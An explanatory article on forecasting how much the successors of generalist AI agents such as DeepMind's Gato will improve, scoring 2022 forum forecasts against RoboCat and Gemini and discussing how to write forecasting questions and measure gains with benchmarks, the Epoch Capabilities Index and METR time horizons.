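# Forecasting how much the next version of a generalist AI agent will improve, and whether scale, data or new algorithms will drive it

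## Gato, and what a forecast of its next version involves

A generalist agent is a single trained AI model that carries out many kinds of task, including actions such as playing a game, operating a computer or moving a robot arm. Developers replace these models quickly, and people who plan around them want to know how much better the next one will be. Forecasting this means estimating the probabilities of different amounts of improvement in the successor, which is the next release that counts as a new version, over a few months to about two years. It also means judging how much of the improvement will come from more computation, better training data and new methods respectively.

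Many people first tried such a forecast when DeepMind, Alphabet's AI laboratory, announced Gato on May 12, 2022. Gato was a single network that played Atari games, captioned images, chatted and stacked blocks with a real robot arm. It was small by the standards of its time, so people guessed at what a large version would do.

### How Gato worked

Gato is a transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models. A transformer reads a sequence of symbols, called tokens, and predicts the next one. In a language model, the tokens stand for words or pieces of words. DeepMind turned Gato's other kinds of data into tokens too. It split text into word pieces from a vocabulary of 32,000, and images into rows of small square patches. A press of a game button is already a whole number, so it needed almost no conversion. A joint torque, the turning force at a robot's joint, can take any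 value in a range, so DeepMind rounded it to one of 1,024 levels and gave each level its own token.

DeepMind's *A Generalist Agent* (2022) describes how the network received all this material during training as one flat sequence. Only its predictions of actions and text counted towards its error, so it never had to predict the next picture or sensor reading. Most of the recorded actions came from specialist AI agents that had learned their tasks by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a reward). Gato learned to output what the expert had done in the same situation, without any trial and error of its own.

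To run Gato on a task, the operator can start the sequence with a demonstration. The game or robot then supplies a first observation, and Gato produces an action one token at a time. The game or robot carries out the action and returns a new observation, which joins the sequence. The network can use only the last 1,024 tokens, or roughly 50 frames of an Atari game.

DeepMind trained Gato on 604 tasks. On 450 of them, it reached at least half the score of the expert it had imitated. It matched or beat average human scores on 23 Atari games, although a version trained only on Atari did better. When it used a robot arm to stack shapes absent from its training, it succeeded about 50% of the time, compared with 49% for a specialist model. Its conversation and captions were rudimentary.

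Gato did all of this with about 1.2 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. GPT-3, the language model OpenAI had released two years earlier, has 175 billion. DeepMind kept Gato small because a robot arm needs new commands in real time, and a much larger network would have computed them too slowly on the hardware of 2022. DeepMind could probably have afforded to train a larger model. The researcher Lennart Heim estimated that training Gato on Google's cloud would cost around $50,000, compared with more than $11 million for PaLM, Google's large language model from that spring.

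### The argument over whether it generalised

Two days after the announcement, Nando de Freitas, one of Gato's creators, wrote on Twitter that it was "all about scale now" and that the game was over. The Next Web's *DeepMind researcher claims new Gato AI could lead to AGI* took this as a claim that artificial general intelligence, or roughly human-level ability at all kinds of tasks, was within reach. De Freitas's colleagues were more careful. In MIT Technology Review's *The hype around DeepMind's new AI model misses what's actually cool about it*, Jackie Kay likened such predictions to predicting the stock market, and Scott Reed called the question very hard. In the same article, Jacob Andreas of MIT distinguished a generalist like Gato, which does many things, from a general system, which would adapt to tasks unlike those in its training. He thought the field was still far from a general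 system.

Practitioners had a more technical complaint that Gato mostly distilled existing agents, meaning it was trained to copy their outputs. Before DeepMind could train Gato on the control tasks, it needed agents that could already do them, some with more than 100 million steps of practice per task. Gato then reproduced their behaviour, often less well, so someone who wanted one of those skills could have used the specialist instead. Years earlier, DeepMind's DQN system had learned Atari games without demonstrations, using a separate network for each game that was about a thousandth of Gato's size.

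The complaint is much weaker if learning one task makes the next one easier, an effect known as transfer, because separate specialists cannot offer that. DeepMind tested for transfer by keeping four tasks out of the training data and then fine-tuning Gato on them, which means training the finished network a little further on a few demonstrations. In three of the four cases, the fine-tuned Gato beat models trained only on the new task. *One Model, Hundreds of Tasks*, a review from the education company DeepLearning.AI, found this more interesting than fitting 600 skills into one network. Sceptics noticed that earlier training helped when it included closely related tasks, did little when it did not, and hurt performance on Boxing, the one held-out Atari game. Four tasks are weak evidence either way. *Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop* (2022), a survey of research on agents that act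 in real or simulated spaces, judged that Gato did not yet fully benefit from its shared network, and noted its creators' hypothesis that sufficient scaling and a better formulation of the problem would greatly improve generalisation.

There were decent reasons to share that expectation. Language models had become much better at unfamiliar tasks as they grew, and the largest of the three Gatos that DeepMind trained was also the best. The stronger score of the Atari-only version suggested that the full Gato had too little capacity for everything it had to learn, a problem that more parameters should ease. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said on Lex Fridman's podcast, as transcribed by the writer gwern, that Gato could be "scaled up massively more" and that the company was already doing so.

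However, imitation may limit how much a larger network can improve, since extra parameters cannot supply skill that the recordings lack. An imitator can still outperform the experts it learns from by avoiding their random mistakes and combining their strengths, and Gato matched or beat its experts on roughly a third of its tasks. But a successor far better than the experts would probably have needed recordings of better play, or a way to learn from its own attempts, as well as a bigger network. The likely size of the gain therefore depended on what DeepMind changed. De Freitas acknowledged this after the opening line of his message, when he called for smarter memory, more efficient use of compute and "innovative data".

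### Scale, data and algorithms

Scale means more training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. For a transformer, this is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. A Gato with ten times the parameters and the same number of tokens would therefore need ten times the compute, and any improvement would come from scale alone.

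Data improvement means better or more varied training material at the same compute. If DeepMind had replaced the recordings of a mediocre Atari agent with those of a strong one, and changed nothing else, the gain would count as data improvement.

New algorithms are changes to the method itself. The usual example is the transformer replacing the LSTM, an older network that processes text one step at a time.

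Research separates data from algorithms much less clearly than these examples suggest. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, define algorithmic progress as the fall over time in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. One method is twice as good as another if it gets the same result on a benchmark, a standard test, with half the compute. This definition conveniently expresses every improvement in a single unit, but cleaner data also lowers the compute a developer needs, so its effect can be counted together with that of a new architecture. Their estimate also leaves out post-training, the later stage that includes reinforcement learning on tasks and accounts for a good deal of what today's agents can do.

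Other studies divide the sources of progress differently. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) counts innovations in architecture, optimisation and "other training practices". *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, separates algorithms, compute and data in image recognition, but "data" there means the size of the dataset, which the definitions above count as part of scale. Epoch AI's later essay, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, groups algorithms and data together as "software progress" and suggests that data accounts for most of it. The essay draws on Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), whose evidence includes spending on data. The data-labelling companies Scale AI and Surge AI each have revenue of around $1 billion, most of it, as far as Millidge can tell, from the big AI laboratories.

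The efficiency of distillation, in which one model learns from another, depends heavily on which compute is counted. DistilBERT, a small language model distilled from a larger one called BERT, kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with about 3% of the compute used to train BERT, according to Epoch AI. That is a thirtyfold gain in efficiency for anyone who already has BERT, but the 3% doesn't include BERT's own training. Gato's training compute likewise leaves out the training of all the specialist agents it copied.

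Effective compute combines scale with efficiency. It is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some reference date, and in most published figures that gain includes better data. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, used the idea to estimate that the effective compute of the largest AI experiments rose 7.5 million times between 2012 and 2018. For a smaller example, suppose that this year's agent took 10^24 FLOP to train and that next year's will take three times as much. According to Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, developers need about six times less compute each year to reach the same capability. Then:

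- This year's agent: 10^24 FLOP × 1 = 10^24 effective FLOP
- Its successor: 3 × 10^24 FLOP × 6 = 1.8 × 10^25 effective FLOP

The successor should perform about as well as a model trained by this year's methods on eighteen times the compute.

The calculation uses one fixed number for the efficiency gain, but the gain may depend on scale and on the choice of benchmark. In the experiments of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an LSTM at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16, so part of the apparent gain from a better algorithm appears only with more compute. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) raises the problem that a "level of performance" seems to depend on the benchmark, and a method that saves a lot of compute on one benchmark may save little on another.

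### Intervals, calibration and the Brier score

Given such doubts, a single figure for next year's progress is not very informative, so forecasters give a range with a probability attached. Epoch AI's essay on software progress gives a best guess of 10 times a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50 times. An 80% interval is a range that the forecaster thinks has an 80% chance of containing the true value, usually with a 10% chance that the value lies above it and a 10% chance that it lies below. If we replace the six in the example with 2 and then with 50, the successor has anywhere from 6 to 150 times the effective compute of this year's agent, even though its actual training compute is known exactly.

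Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and what happens. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events an 80% chance, about 80% of them happen, and about 80% of the forecaster's 80% intervals contain the right answer. One forecast isn't enough to check this, and ten provide only weak evidence. A forecaster whose "80%" events happen only 60% of the time still has about a one in six chance of seeing eight or more out of ten happen.

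Calibration alone doesn't make forecasts useful. If half of all new agents beat some target, a forecaster who always answers 50% is perfectly calibrated but gives no indication of which agents are more likely to beat it. The Brier score measures both calibration and how well forecasts distinguish between such cases. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better.

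Suppose a forecaster gives 80% to the statement that Gato's successor will reach half the expert score on at least 500 of the same 604 tasks. If it does, the forecast's score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. If it falls short, the forecast's score is (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64. A forecast of 50% would score 0.25 in either case. If eight of ten such statements come true, saying 80% each time gives an average of 0.16, while saying 95% each time gives 0.18, because the two misses are penalized more heavily. A forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the probability they believe.

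### Where the past cases come from

A forecaster usually starts from a base rate, which is how often, or by how much, something happened in comparable past cases. Few agents are closely comparable to Gato. *Making Universal Policies Universal* (2025) still describes it as the agent trained on the most diverse set of decision-making tasks, and observes that training such agents from scratch takes so much computation that researchers have begun to build on large existing models instead. *From Multimodal LLMs to Generalist Embodied Agents* (2024) describes one such effort, which adapted a language model that can also read images to robot manipulation, navigation, video games and the control of computer screens. The resulting agent succeeded 83% of the time at picking up objects in simulated rooms it had never seen.

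Most general-purpose agents now in use are large language models with tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code. New ones come out often, and outside groups test them on the same tasks year after year. The evaluation group METR timed human programmers on a set of tasks and then tested successive models on them. GPT-2 could do tasks that take a person about two seconds, and GPT-5 could do tasks that take around three hours, which the newsletter Understanding AI calculates is a 5,400-fold increase. Agents like Gato have no comparable record, so most base rates for a successor come from language models, and largely from their work on software. A forecast about a robot arm can use those rates but needs wider intervals.

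## Writing a question that can be settled: the 2022 forecasts of Gato's successor

In 2022, a few months after Hassabis mentioned that DeepMind was scaling up Gato, Amal, a user of the forum LessWrong, invited its readers to predict the result. In the post, *What will the scaled up GATO look like?*, Amal guessed that the new version would arrive around the turn of the year, perhaps with several hundred billion parameters or even trillions.

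Few people answered. One commenter said that specific questions would take less effort to answer, and suggested asking how much higher, on average, the next version would score on the measures in Gato's paper. Amal then added seven questions and credited the idea to Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress. Amal asked how many parameters the model would have, how long its context window (the amount of material it can use at once) would be, and what data it would train on. The other questions were whether DeepMind would add a more advanced method, such as long-term memory or reinforcement learning; whether learning one kind of task would help with another; whether chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out its reasoning before it answers, would help it more than it would help a language model of the same size; and whether it could play new Atari games without training on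 them.

Kokotajlo's suggested question about average scores isn't on this list. Amal found percentages hard to predict because the datasets behind them were not well known. As a result, most forecasts in the thread are about how DeepMind would build the successor, and very few are about how well it would perform.

### The forecasts

Kokotajlo answered first and said his numbers were rough guesses. He was 75% confident that the successor would have between 5 and 50 billion parameters and a context window two to four times as long as Gato's. He gave a 75% chance that it would use no significant new algorithms, "just some minor things" or nothing at all, and a 90% chance that it would have a bigger suite of training tasks. He put transfer at 70%, by which he meant that the paper would make it clear that, on most of the tasks studied, the successor would probably beat a version of itself given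 the same training on that task and none on the others. He also gave a 90% chance that the successor would still play unfamiliar Atari games worse than humans do.

Amal made two forecasts. The first described a Gato-like model two years ahead, with about a trillion parameters, a context window of around 40,000 tokens, and enough programming skill to rank in the top 10% of competitors. The second applied only if a new version appeared within four months. It gave an 80% interval of 50 to 200 billion parameters, a 50% chance of no major algorithmic improvement, and an 80% chance of more text, images, video, audio and games in the training data. Amal also gave a 75% chance of visible transfer and an 80% chance that the model would fail to match humans on new Atari games.

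The forecasters disagreed sharply about the model's size, with two intervals that meet only at 50 billion parameters. A forecaster who expected DeepMind to keep the model fast enough to control a robot arm had reason to expect a modest increase. Another commenter pointed out that DeepMind could train a model with 100 billion parameters and then shrink it for uses that need speed.

A commenter also objected to Kokotajlo's forecast about algorithms, saying they would be very surprised if DeepMind changed nothing at all. Its programmers would surely work on the method, they argued, and the team would spend more compute on training only when it had some improvement to show. This argument is sensible, and Hassabis later gave it some support when he described half of his company's effort as scaling and half as inventing new architectures and algorithms. But the argument implies only that something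 would change, and Kokotajlo had already allowed for minor changes. The two commenters may hardly have disagreed, but they had no way to find out because neither had said how to tell a minor change from a significant one.

### What DeepMind built next

DeepMind has never released a model called Gato 2. In the February 2024 interview *Demis Hassabis*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Hassabis, "What ever happened to Gato?" Hassabis replied that the company was still working on such systems and trying to build the ideas into future generations of Gemini, Google's main family of AI models, and he described its robotics work as a follow-up to Gato.

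RoboCat, from June 2023, is the system closest to Gato in design. Bousmalis, Vezzani and colleagues (*RoboCat*, 2023) took Gato's transformer and its way of turning joint positions and actions into tokens, and trained the network to handle objects with robot arms. RoboCat has 1.18 billion parameters, the same number that the LessWrong post *Gato's Generalisation* gives for Gato. Both have a context window of 1,024 tokens.

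The differences are in the data and the training method. Bousmalis and colleagues used a separate, previously trained network to compress each camera image into a grid of 64 tokens. An operator sets RoboCat a task by showing it a picture of the finished result. Unlike Gato, RoboCat also predicted during training what the camera would show five time steps later. The researchers used earlier versions of the model to produce training data. They fine-tuned a version on a few hundred human demonstrations of a new task, had it attempt the task many times on real robots, and added the recordings to the next version's training set. The final RoboCat learned 240 variations of its robot tasks in general training and another 13 through fine-tuning.

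The thread itself settled on a different successor, Gemini. A later commenter was highly confident that it would be the scaled-up Gato, a few months before its release, and Amal made a similar guess about a coming Google model elsewhere on the forum. Google released Gemini 1.0 in December 2023. *Gemini* (Gemini Team, 2023) describes a model trained on text, images, audio and video together, with a context window of about 32,000 tokens. It came in three sizes, Ultra, Pro and Nano, and Google published parameter counts only for the two versions of Nano. The paper reports no robot control. Answering Patel two months after the release, Hassabis still placed Gato's ideas in future versions, which counts somewhat against calling Gemini 1.0 the successor.

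Later models match some of Gato's abilities better. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) describes an agent of the same name, built by fine-tuning a small Gemini model on recordings of people playing games. The agent looks at the screen, uses a virtual keyboard and mouse, and can discuss what it is doing. The team tested it on ASKA, a Viking survival game, and on 50 tasks in Minecraft, after keeping both games out of the gameplay training. This is close to the question about unseen Atari games, although the underlying Gemini model had probably been trained on a lot of text about Minecraft. But the team presents SIMA 2 as the successor to SIMA 1, an earlier game-playing agent, not Gato.

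The robotics line has also continued. Parada (2026) announced three models on July 30, 2026, in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*. One turns images and instructions into movement and can control an entire humanoid robot, including a hand with 22 movable joints. Another plans tasks and talks to people, and the third is a smaller action model that runs on the robot itself.

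### Scoring the forecasts under two readings

The table shows how the forecasts score with RoboCat as the successor and then with Gemini 1.0, without applying Amal's four-month limit. Applied strictly, that limit would cancel all of Amal's short-range forecasts, because four months from any date in 2022 ends by April 2023, before either model appeared.

| Forecast | Kokotajlo | Amal | If RoboCat is the successor | If Gemini 1.0 is the successor |
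|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 75%: 5–50 billion | 80%: 50–200 billion | Both wrong (1.18 billion) | Unknown: Google kept the larger sizes secret |
| Context window 2–4 times Gato's | 75% | 80% | Wrong (no change) | Wrong (about 32 times) |
| No major new algorithm | 75% | 50% | **Right**, if only reinforcement learning or memory counts as major | **Probably wrong** |
| More tasks or kinds of data | 90% | 80% | **Wrong** (253 robot tasks, against Gato's 604 varied ones) | **Right** for text, images, audio and video, but not for games |
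| Transfer between tasks | 70% | 75% | Right for Kokotajlo; Amal's version concerns games, which RoboCat does not play | Unknown: no comparison that isolates transfer |
| More help from chain of thought than a language model of similar size gets | 60%, if tested | 70% | Void: RoboCat does not use language | Unknown: no comparison at equal size |
| Worse than humans at unseen Atari games | 90% | 80% | Not tested | Not tested |

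The answers in bold depend on which model counts as the successor. Kokotajlo's 90% for a bigger suite of tasks has a nearly perfect Brier score of 0.01 if the successor is Gemini and a very poor 0.81 if it is RoboCat. His forecast about algorithms does better with RoboCat, scoring 0.06 against 0.56 with Gemini. If his 75% applies separately to the parameters and the context window, five of his forecasts can be scored under RoboCat, averaging 0.42, and three under Gemini, averaging 0.38. In both cases he would have done better by answering 50% every time. These scores are weak evidence about his skill, because all the forecasts concern a single model and one wrong idea about DeepMind's plans could have made several of them less accurate.

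Some of the scores in the table rest on judgement. RoboCat's paper contains good evidence of transfer. The full model did better on a group of building tasks than a model of the same size trained only on those tasks, and it beat most of the single-task models that Bousmalis and colleagues trained for comparison. But those single-task models had different architectures from RoboCat's, and nobody trained a separate RoboCat on each task, which is the comparison in Kokotajlo's definition. He had asked only that the advantage be "probably" clear from the paper, so the forecast seems right. The Gemini Team likewise found that a jointly trained model could beat systems built for a single type of material. Those systems differed from Gemini in size and training data, so the comparison doesn't show whether learning from video, for example, made Gemini better at text.

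The Atari forecasts are more awkward to score, because RoboCat controls robot arms and cannot play Atari. A literal reader could mark "worse than humans" as right, but Kokotajlo and Amal clearly meant a model that would try the games and play them badly. Kokotajlo worded his forecast about chain of thought better, since it applied only if DeepMind tested the technique.

Amal's two-year forecast depended less on which model counted as Gato's successor, because it covered any Gato-like model. Amal predicted a context window of 40,000 tokens, close to Gemini's 32,000, and a place in the top 10% of competitive programmers. AlphaCode 2, which combined Gemini with search and other tools, reached the top 15% in December 2023, with most of a year left in the forecast period. The original AlphaCode had ranked in about the top half.

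### Naming the successor by a test

Identifying a successor by name is easiest but unreliable. DeepMind dropped Gato's name while continuing the work, and names can be confusing even when a company keeps them. Google DeepMind's web pages *Gemini Robotics 2* and *Gemini Robotics 2.5* describe what appears to be the same action model in nearly the same words, so two people who had bet on "the next version after Gemini Robotics 2" could reasonably disagree about whether it had come out.

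A better test defines the successor as the first model whose own paper describes it as using Gato's architecture. RoboCat passes easily, but Gemini would probably fail because its paper credits other models for its approach to images.

A forecaster who cares about what the model can do needs a question that tests its abilities. DeepMind had presented Gato as one network for very different tasks, so the test might require a single network that can play video games, hold a conversation and control a real robot. None of the four candidates is known to pass. RoboCat can't converse, and Gemini 1.0's paper describes neither robot control nor game playing. SIMA 2 acts only in virtual worlds. Gemini Robotics 2 uses one model to talk and plan and another to control movement. Requiring only two of the three abilities would admit SIMA 2, even though it has never moved a physical object.

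Strict tests are therefore likely to leave a question unanswered, but a model nobody had in mind may pass loose ones. The choice should depend on why someone is asking. A company that wants to automate a packing line should probably require control of a real robot and ignore the other tests, since a better chatbot would hardly affect its plans.

The word "release" needs a definition too. Bousmalis and colleagues described RoboCat as for research use only. InfoQ (2025) reported that SIMA 2 came out as a limited preview for a small group of academics and game developers. Parada made the planning model of Gemini Robotics 2 available through Google's public developer site but restricted both action models to early-access partners. A question about the action models' release was settled in July 2026 if an announcement by the company counts, but would still be open if any developer must be able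 to use them.

### When the answer stays secret

Even a correct forecast of a successor's parameter count may be a poor guide to its abilities, because a successor can be smaller and much better. Asking about parameters was natural in 2022 because leading language models had been growing very quickly. In *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, Ege Erdil describes roughly a thousandfold increase from GPT-1 to GPT-3 and another tenfold increase to GPT-4. The trend reversed in 2023, and later leading models were about a tenth of GPT-4's size.

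Companies have also stopped publishing parameter counts. The simplest rule is to void the question when the count is secret, so that nobody gains or loses. This can distort a forecaster's record, though, because secrecy isn't random. Google published the sizes of its Nano models, which have 1.8 and 3.25 billion parameters, but withheld those of Pro and Ultra. A record that included only published sizes would make Google's models look tiny. The alternative is to name an outside group in advance and accept its estimate, if it publishes one.

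The Gemini family also includes Nano, which Google trained by distilling larger Gemini models, much as the commenter had suggested DeepMind might do for robots. A question about "the size of the successor" therefore has to specify which model it means, such as the largest or the one that achieves the main reported results.

Secrecy can also keep questions about methods, data and compute from being settled, and some of these are better replaced than voided. A forecaster who mainly wants to know how useful a model will be can instead ask how it will score on a public test that anyone with access to the model can run.

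### Defining a major algorithmic improvement

Whether RoboCat contained a major new method depends on what counts as major. Amal gave reinforcement learning and memory as examples, and expected a new tokeniser, the component that turns data into tokens, whether or not there was a major improvement. By this standard, the forecast of no major improvement was right, because RoboCat still learned only by imitation and had no memory beyond its short window. Its new way of encoding images was the kind of lesser change Amal had expected.

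Someone else could reasonably count the agent's generation of its own training data as the main advance. Bousmalis and colleagues found this in none of the other robot systems they surveyed. They also tested it separately by training two smaller models on the same tasks and demonstrations, adding the self-generated recordings for only one of them. That model did better on all four new tasks. But the extra recordings might count as better data rather than a better algorithm. The attempts described earlier to divide up progress have the same problem.

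A question can avoid most of this argument by listing signs that a reader can check in the developer's paper. For a successor to Gato, it might ask whether:

- training includes rewards for the model's own attempts at tasks
- the model can store and retrieve information from outside its context window
- training requires the model to predict something that Gato did not have to predict

RoboCat shows only the last of these signs, because it was trained to predict future images. A forecast that at least one sign would appear would have been right, but not one that specified reinforcement learning. A new method may contribute almost nothing, and the signs don't measure how much it matters. If the developer has trained versions with and without the change, the question can instead require a minimum difference between their scores. Developers often skip that experiment or don't publish the results,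 so the question also needs a rule for missing evidence.

Gemini would be harder to judge because the Gemini Team wrote that the models required innovations in algorithms, data and infrastructure, but did not give enough detail for an outsider to compare their importance. Nearly every release would satisfy a rule that accepts any claim of innovation.

### Fixing the test, the effort and the date

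Small differences in testing can change a score by as much as the improvement a forecaster is trying to predict. The Gemini Team reported an example from HellaSwag, a test in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of a passage. Gemini Ultra scored 96%, against 92.3% for GPT-4, after a hundred extra training steps on specific website extracts that corresponded to HellaSwag's own training material. The team thought this mostly showed how sensitive the test was to training data, and it published only scores from a version of the test that it had cleaned of leaked material. A forecasting question about "the HellaSwag score" could therefore have more than one correct answer.

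Effort includes any help the model gets from people or computers during a test. Gemini Ultra got its best result on MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, by writing out several lines of reasoning for each question, for example 8 or 32, and choosing the most common answer when enough of them agreed. For RoboCat, the important effort was the human work of providing demonstrations. After fine-tuning on 500 demonstrations, it succeeded 56% of the time at lifting a gear with a type of arm and hand it had never controlled before, and with 1,000 it succeeded 86% of the time. A question should therefore state how many demonstrations, attempts and tools it allows, and apply the same limits to the old and new models.

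The date affects the forecast itself as well as when the question closes. Amal expected 50 to 200 billion parameters if the next version was released within four months, and about a trillion if it was released within two years. Both forecasts could have been sensible, because a model due in four months is probably already in training, while a later one can benefit from newer hardware and a bigger budget. Applying the four-month forecast to a model released later would therefore be a mistake. Kokotajlo set no date, so his forecasts could stay open indefinitely.

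### Asking about release and quality separately

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 40% chance that a successor will come out this year and a 70% chance that, if it does, it will pass some test. The chance of both is 0.4 × 0.7, or 28%. If the forecaster publishes only the 28% and no successor comes out, the forecast will look fairly good, but it won't show whether the 70% was sensible. If the forecaster instead publishes the 40% and the 70% as answers to separate questions, the 40% is scored and the 70% is void because there was no successor to test.

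Amal did half of this by writing "if a new version of GATO appears in next 4 months", but never gave a probability for that condition. That probability would have been the easiest forecast in the thread to score.

Someone writing the questions again at the end of 2022, with an interest in robots, might have put them like this:

- **Release:** By December 31, 2023, will DeepMind publish a paper on a model that the paper describes as using Gato's architecture and that controls a real robot arm? The first such paper counts.
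- **Quality:** If so, will that model's average success rate at stacking the five standard sets of blocks in the RGB-Stacking benchmark, on real arms and without fine-tuning for the test, be at least 10 percentage points higher than Gato's? If the paper gives no such result, the question is void.

RoboCat makes the answer to the question about release yes and the answer to the question about quality no. The second answer is no because Bousmalis and colleagues report an average of 80% for RoboCat and 78% for Gato on the five sets of blocks.

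A different choice of task would have reversed that second answer. When the researchers fine-tuned a version of RoboCat on 500 demonstrations of stacking a blue block on a green one, it succeeded 88% of the time, compared with 60% for Gato using the same demonstrations. The comparison isn't perfectly even. Gato also had extra simulated practice at the task, but it had not seen those blocks in its original training. Still, a forecaster in 2022 could have written a clear question about either test, and the successor's improvement would have been 2 percentage points on one and 28 on the other.

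## Choosing a measure of improvement

Percentage points are harder to gain near the top or bottom of a test than in the middle. RoboCat gained 28 points on one stacking test and 2 on another, but this doesn't mean that it improved fourteen times as much on the first. If a model scores 98%, its successor can gain at most 2 points, however good it is. A model that scores 0% may be close to solving the easiest question or nowhere near it.

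The practical range of test scores is often narrower than 0% to 100%. Guessing earns about 25% on a test with four options per question. On the MMLU exam, around 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a score much above 93% would suggest cheating. Leading models have scored between 88% and 93% since 2024, and Understanding AI notes that differences this small could be random noise.

### How a score depends on ability

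In *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, Epoch AI describes the relationship between ability and score with an S-shaped curve:

score = σ(α(C − D))

- C is the model's capability, on a scale with no natural unit.
- D is the benchmark's difficulty. A model whose capability equals D scores 50%.
- α is the benchmark's slope, which is steep if its questions are all about equally hard and shallow if they range from easy to very hard.
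- σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.

Suppose a model's capability rises from 2.0 to 2.5, which on Epoch AI's scale is roughly the difference between the October 2024 Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3. Three hypothetical tests all have a slope of 4 but differ in difficulty. On the test of middle difficulty, 2.25, the old model scores σ(4 × (2.0 − 2.25)) = σ(−1), or 27%, and the new model scores σ(1), or 73%.

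| Test | Difficulty (D) | Score at C = 2.0 | Score at C = 2.5 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1.50 | 88% | 98% | 10 points |
| Middling | 2.25 | 27% | 73% | 46 points |
| Hard | 3.25 | 0.7% | 4.7% | 4 points |

The same improvement adds 46 points on one test and 4 on a harder one. Someone who saw only the harder test might find the new model disappointing.

A forecaster can undo the curve by converting each score p to its logit, ln(p/(1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds of success. In the example, the logit rises by 2 on all three tests. Real tests have different slopes, so their gains in logits also differ, but the gains no longer shrink just because a score is near 0 or 1.

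For RoboCat, converting to logits changes little. Its gain from 78% to 80% is 0.12 logits, and its gain from 60% to 88% is 1.59, still thirteen times as large. Most of the gap between the two results must come from something else, such as RoboCat's fine-tuning for the second task.

Converting scores to logits does not make a saturated test, one on which the best models already score near the maximum, a reliable measure of improvement, because a single lucky answer can look like a large gain. On an exam with 100 questions, going from 98 right answers to 99 adds 0.7 logits, while going from 50 to 51 adds 0.04.

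### Combining benchmarks into an index

A single benchmark is informative only while models score in the middle of its range, which may last a year or two. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) covers a longer period by combining many benchmarks. If one group of models was evaluated on benchmarks A and B, and a later group on B and C, their scores on B show how the two groups compare, so A and C can be put on the same scale.

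For the paper, Epoch AI collected 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. It left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks. A program then adjusted every model's C and every benchmark's D and α together until the formula's predictions were as close as possible to the real scores, with a mild penalty on extreme values.

The scores don't determine the scale's zero point or the size of its units. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged. The paper sets the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, to 0 and its slope to 1. For the public index, Epoch AI instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. An ECI of 150 therefore has no meaning by itself, but a forecaster can translate it into test results. Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* lists a version of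 GPT-5 mini at about 142, with 78% on a mock version of the AIME, an American school mathematics competition, and 19% on the much harder FrontierMath.

To test the formula, Epoch AI repeatedly hid a tenth of the scores and predicted them from the rest. The predictions explained 86% of the variation in the scores (R² = 0.86), with a typical error of about 10 percentage points. That is accurate enough to place a model roughly, but a 10-point error could easily exceed the difference between two releases on one benchmark. Forecasting an unreleased successor is also harder than this test, because the successor has no results to predict from, while the models with hidden scores had other results available.

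The formula gives each model a single number, so it predicts scores poorly when developers specialise. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix problems in real software, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which relies on images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. In another analysis, Epoch AI found a second pattern in the scores, strong coding with weak vision and mathematics, and named it "Claudiness". A forecaster who predicts the next Claude's coding score from its expected ECI alone will therefore probably guess too low.

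The index also changes after publication. Epoch AI now uses 41 benchmarks, and each new result can slightly change old models' scores because the program fits all the results together. For a question about a gain in ECI, both models' scores should come from the same version of the index, on a stated date.

### Measuring the length of tasks

METR's time horizon replaces the abstract scale with human working time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), by Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR, defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time that people typically take over tasks the model completes half the time. METR hires professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. If it has no usable times for a task, someone estimates how long it would take. An AI agent then attempts each task several times,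 and METR fits a curve to its passes and failures:

chance of success = σ(β(ln h − ln t))

Here, t is the task's length in human time, h is the agent's 50% horizon, and β describes how sharply its success falls as tasks get longer. This is nearly the same as Epoch AI's formula, with ln h as capability and ln t as difficulty. The main difference is that METR measures a task's difficulty by timing people, whereas Epoch AI infers a benchmark's difficulty from the models' scores.

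The curve also gives horizons for other success rates. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours has an 80% horizon of 30 minutes if β is 1 and 7.5 minutes if β is 0.5. Claude Opus 4.6, released in early 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of just over one hour, so anyone writing a forecasting question has to specify the success rate.

The two hours in a two-hour horizon refer to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works. An agent with that horizon may not be able to do everything a person does in two hours. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the people it times are new to each project, and the tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, unlike most paid work. The agent's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks instead of being 50% on each. On tasks of 90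 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### Why the longest horizons are uncertain

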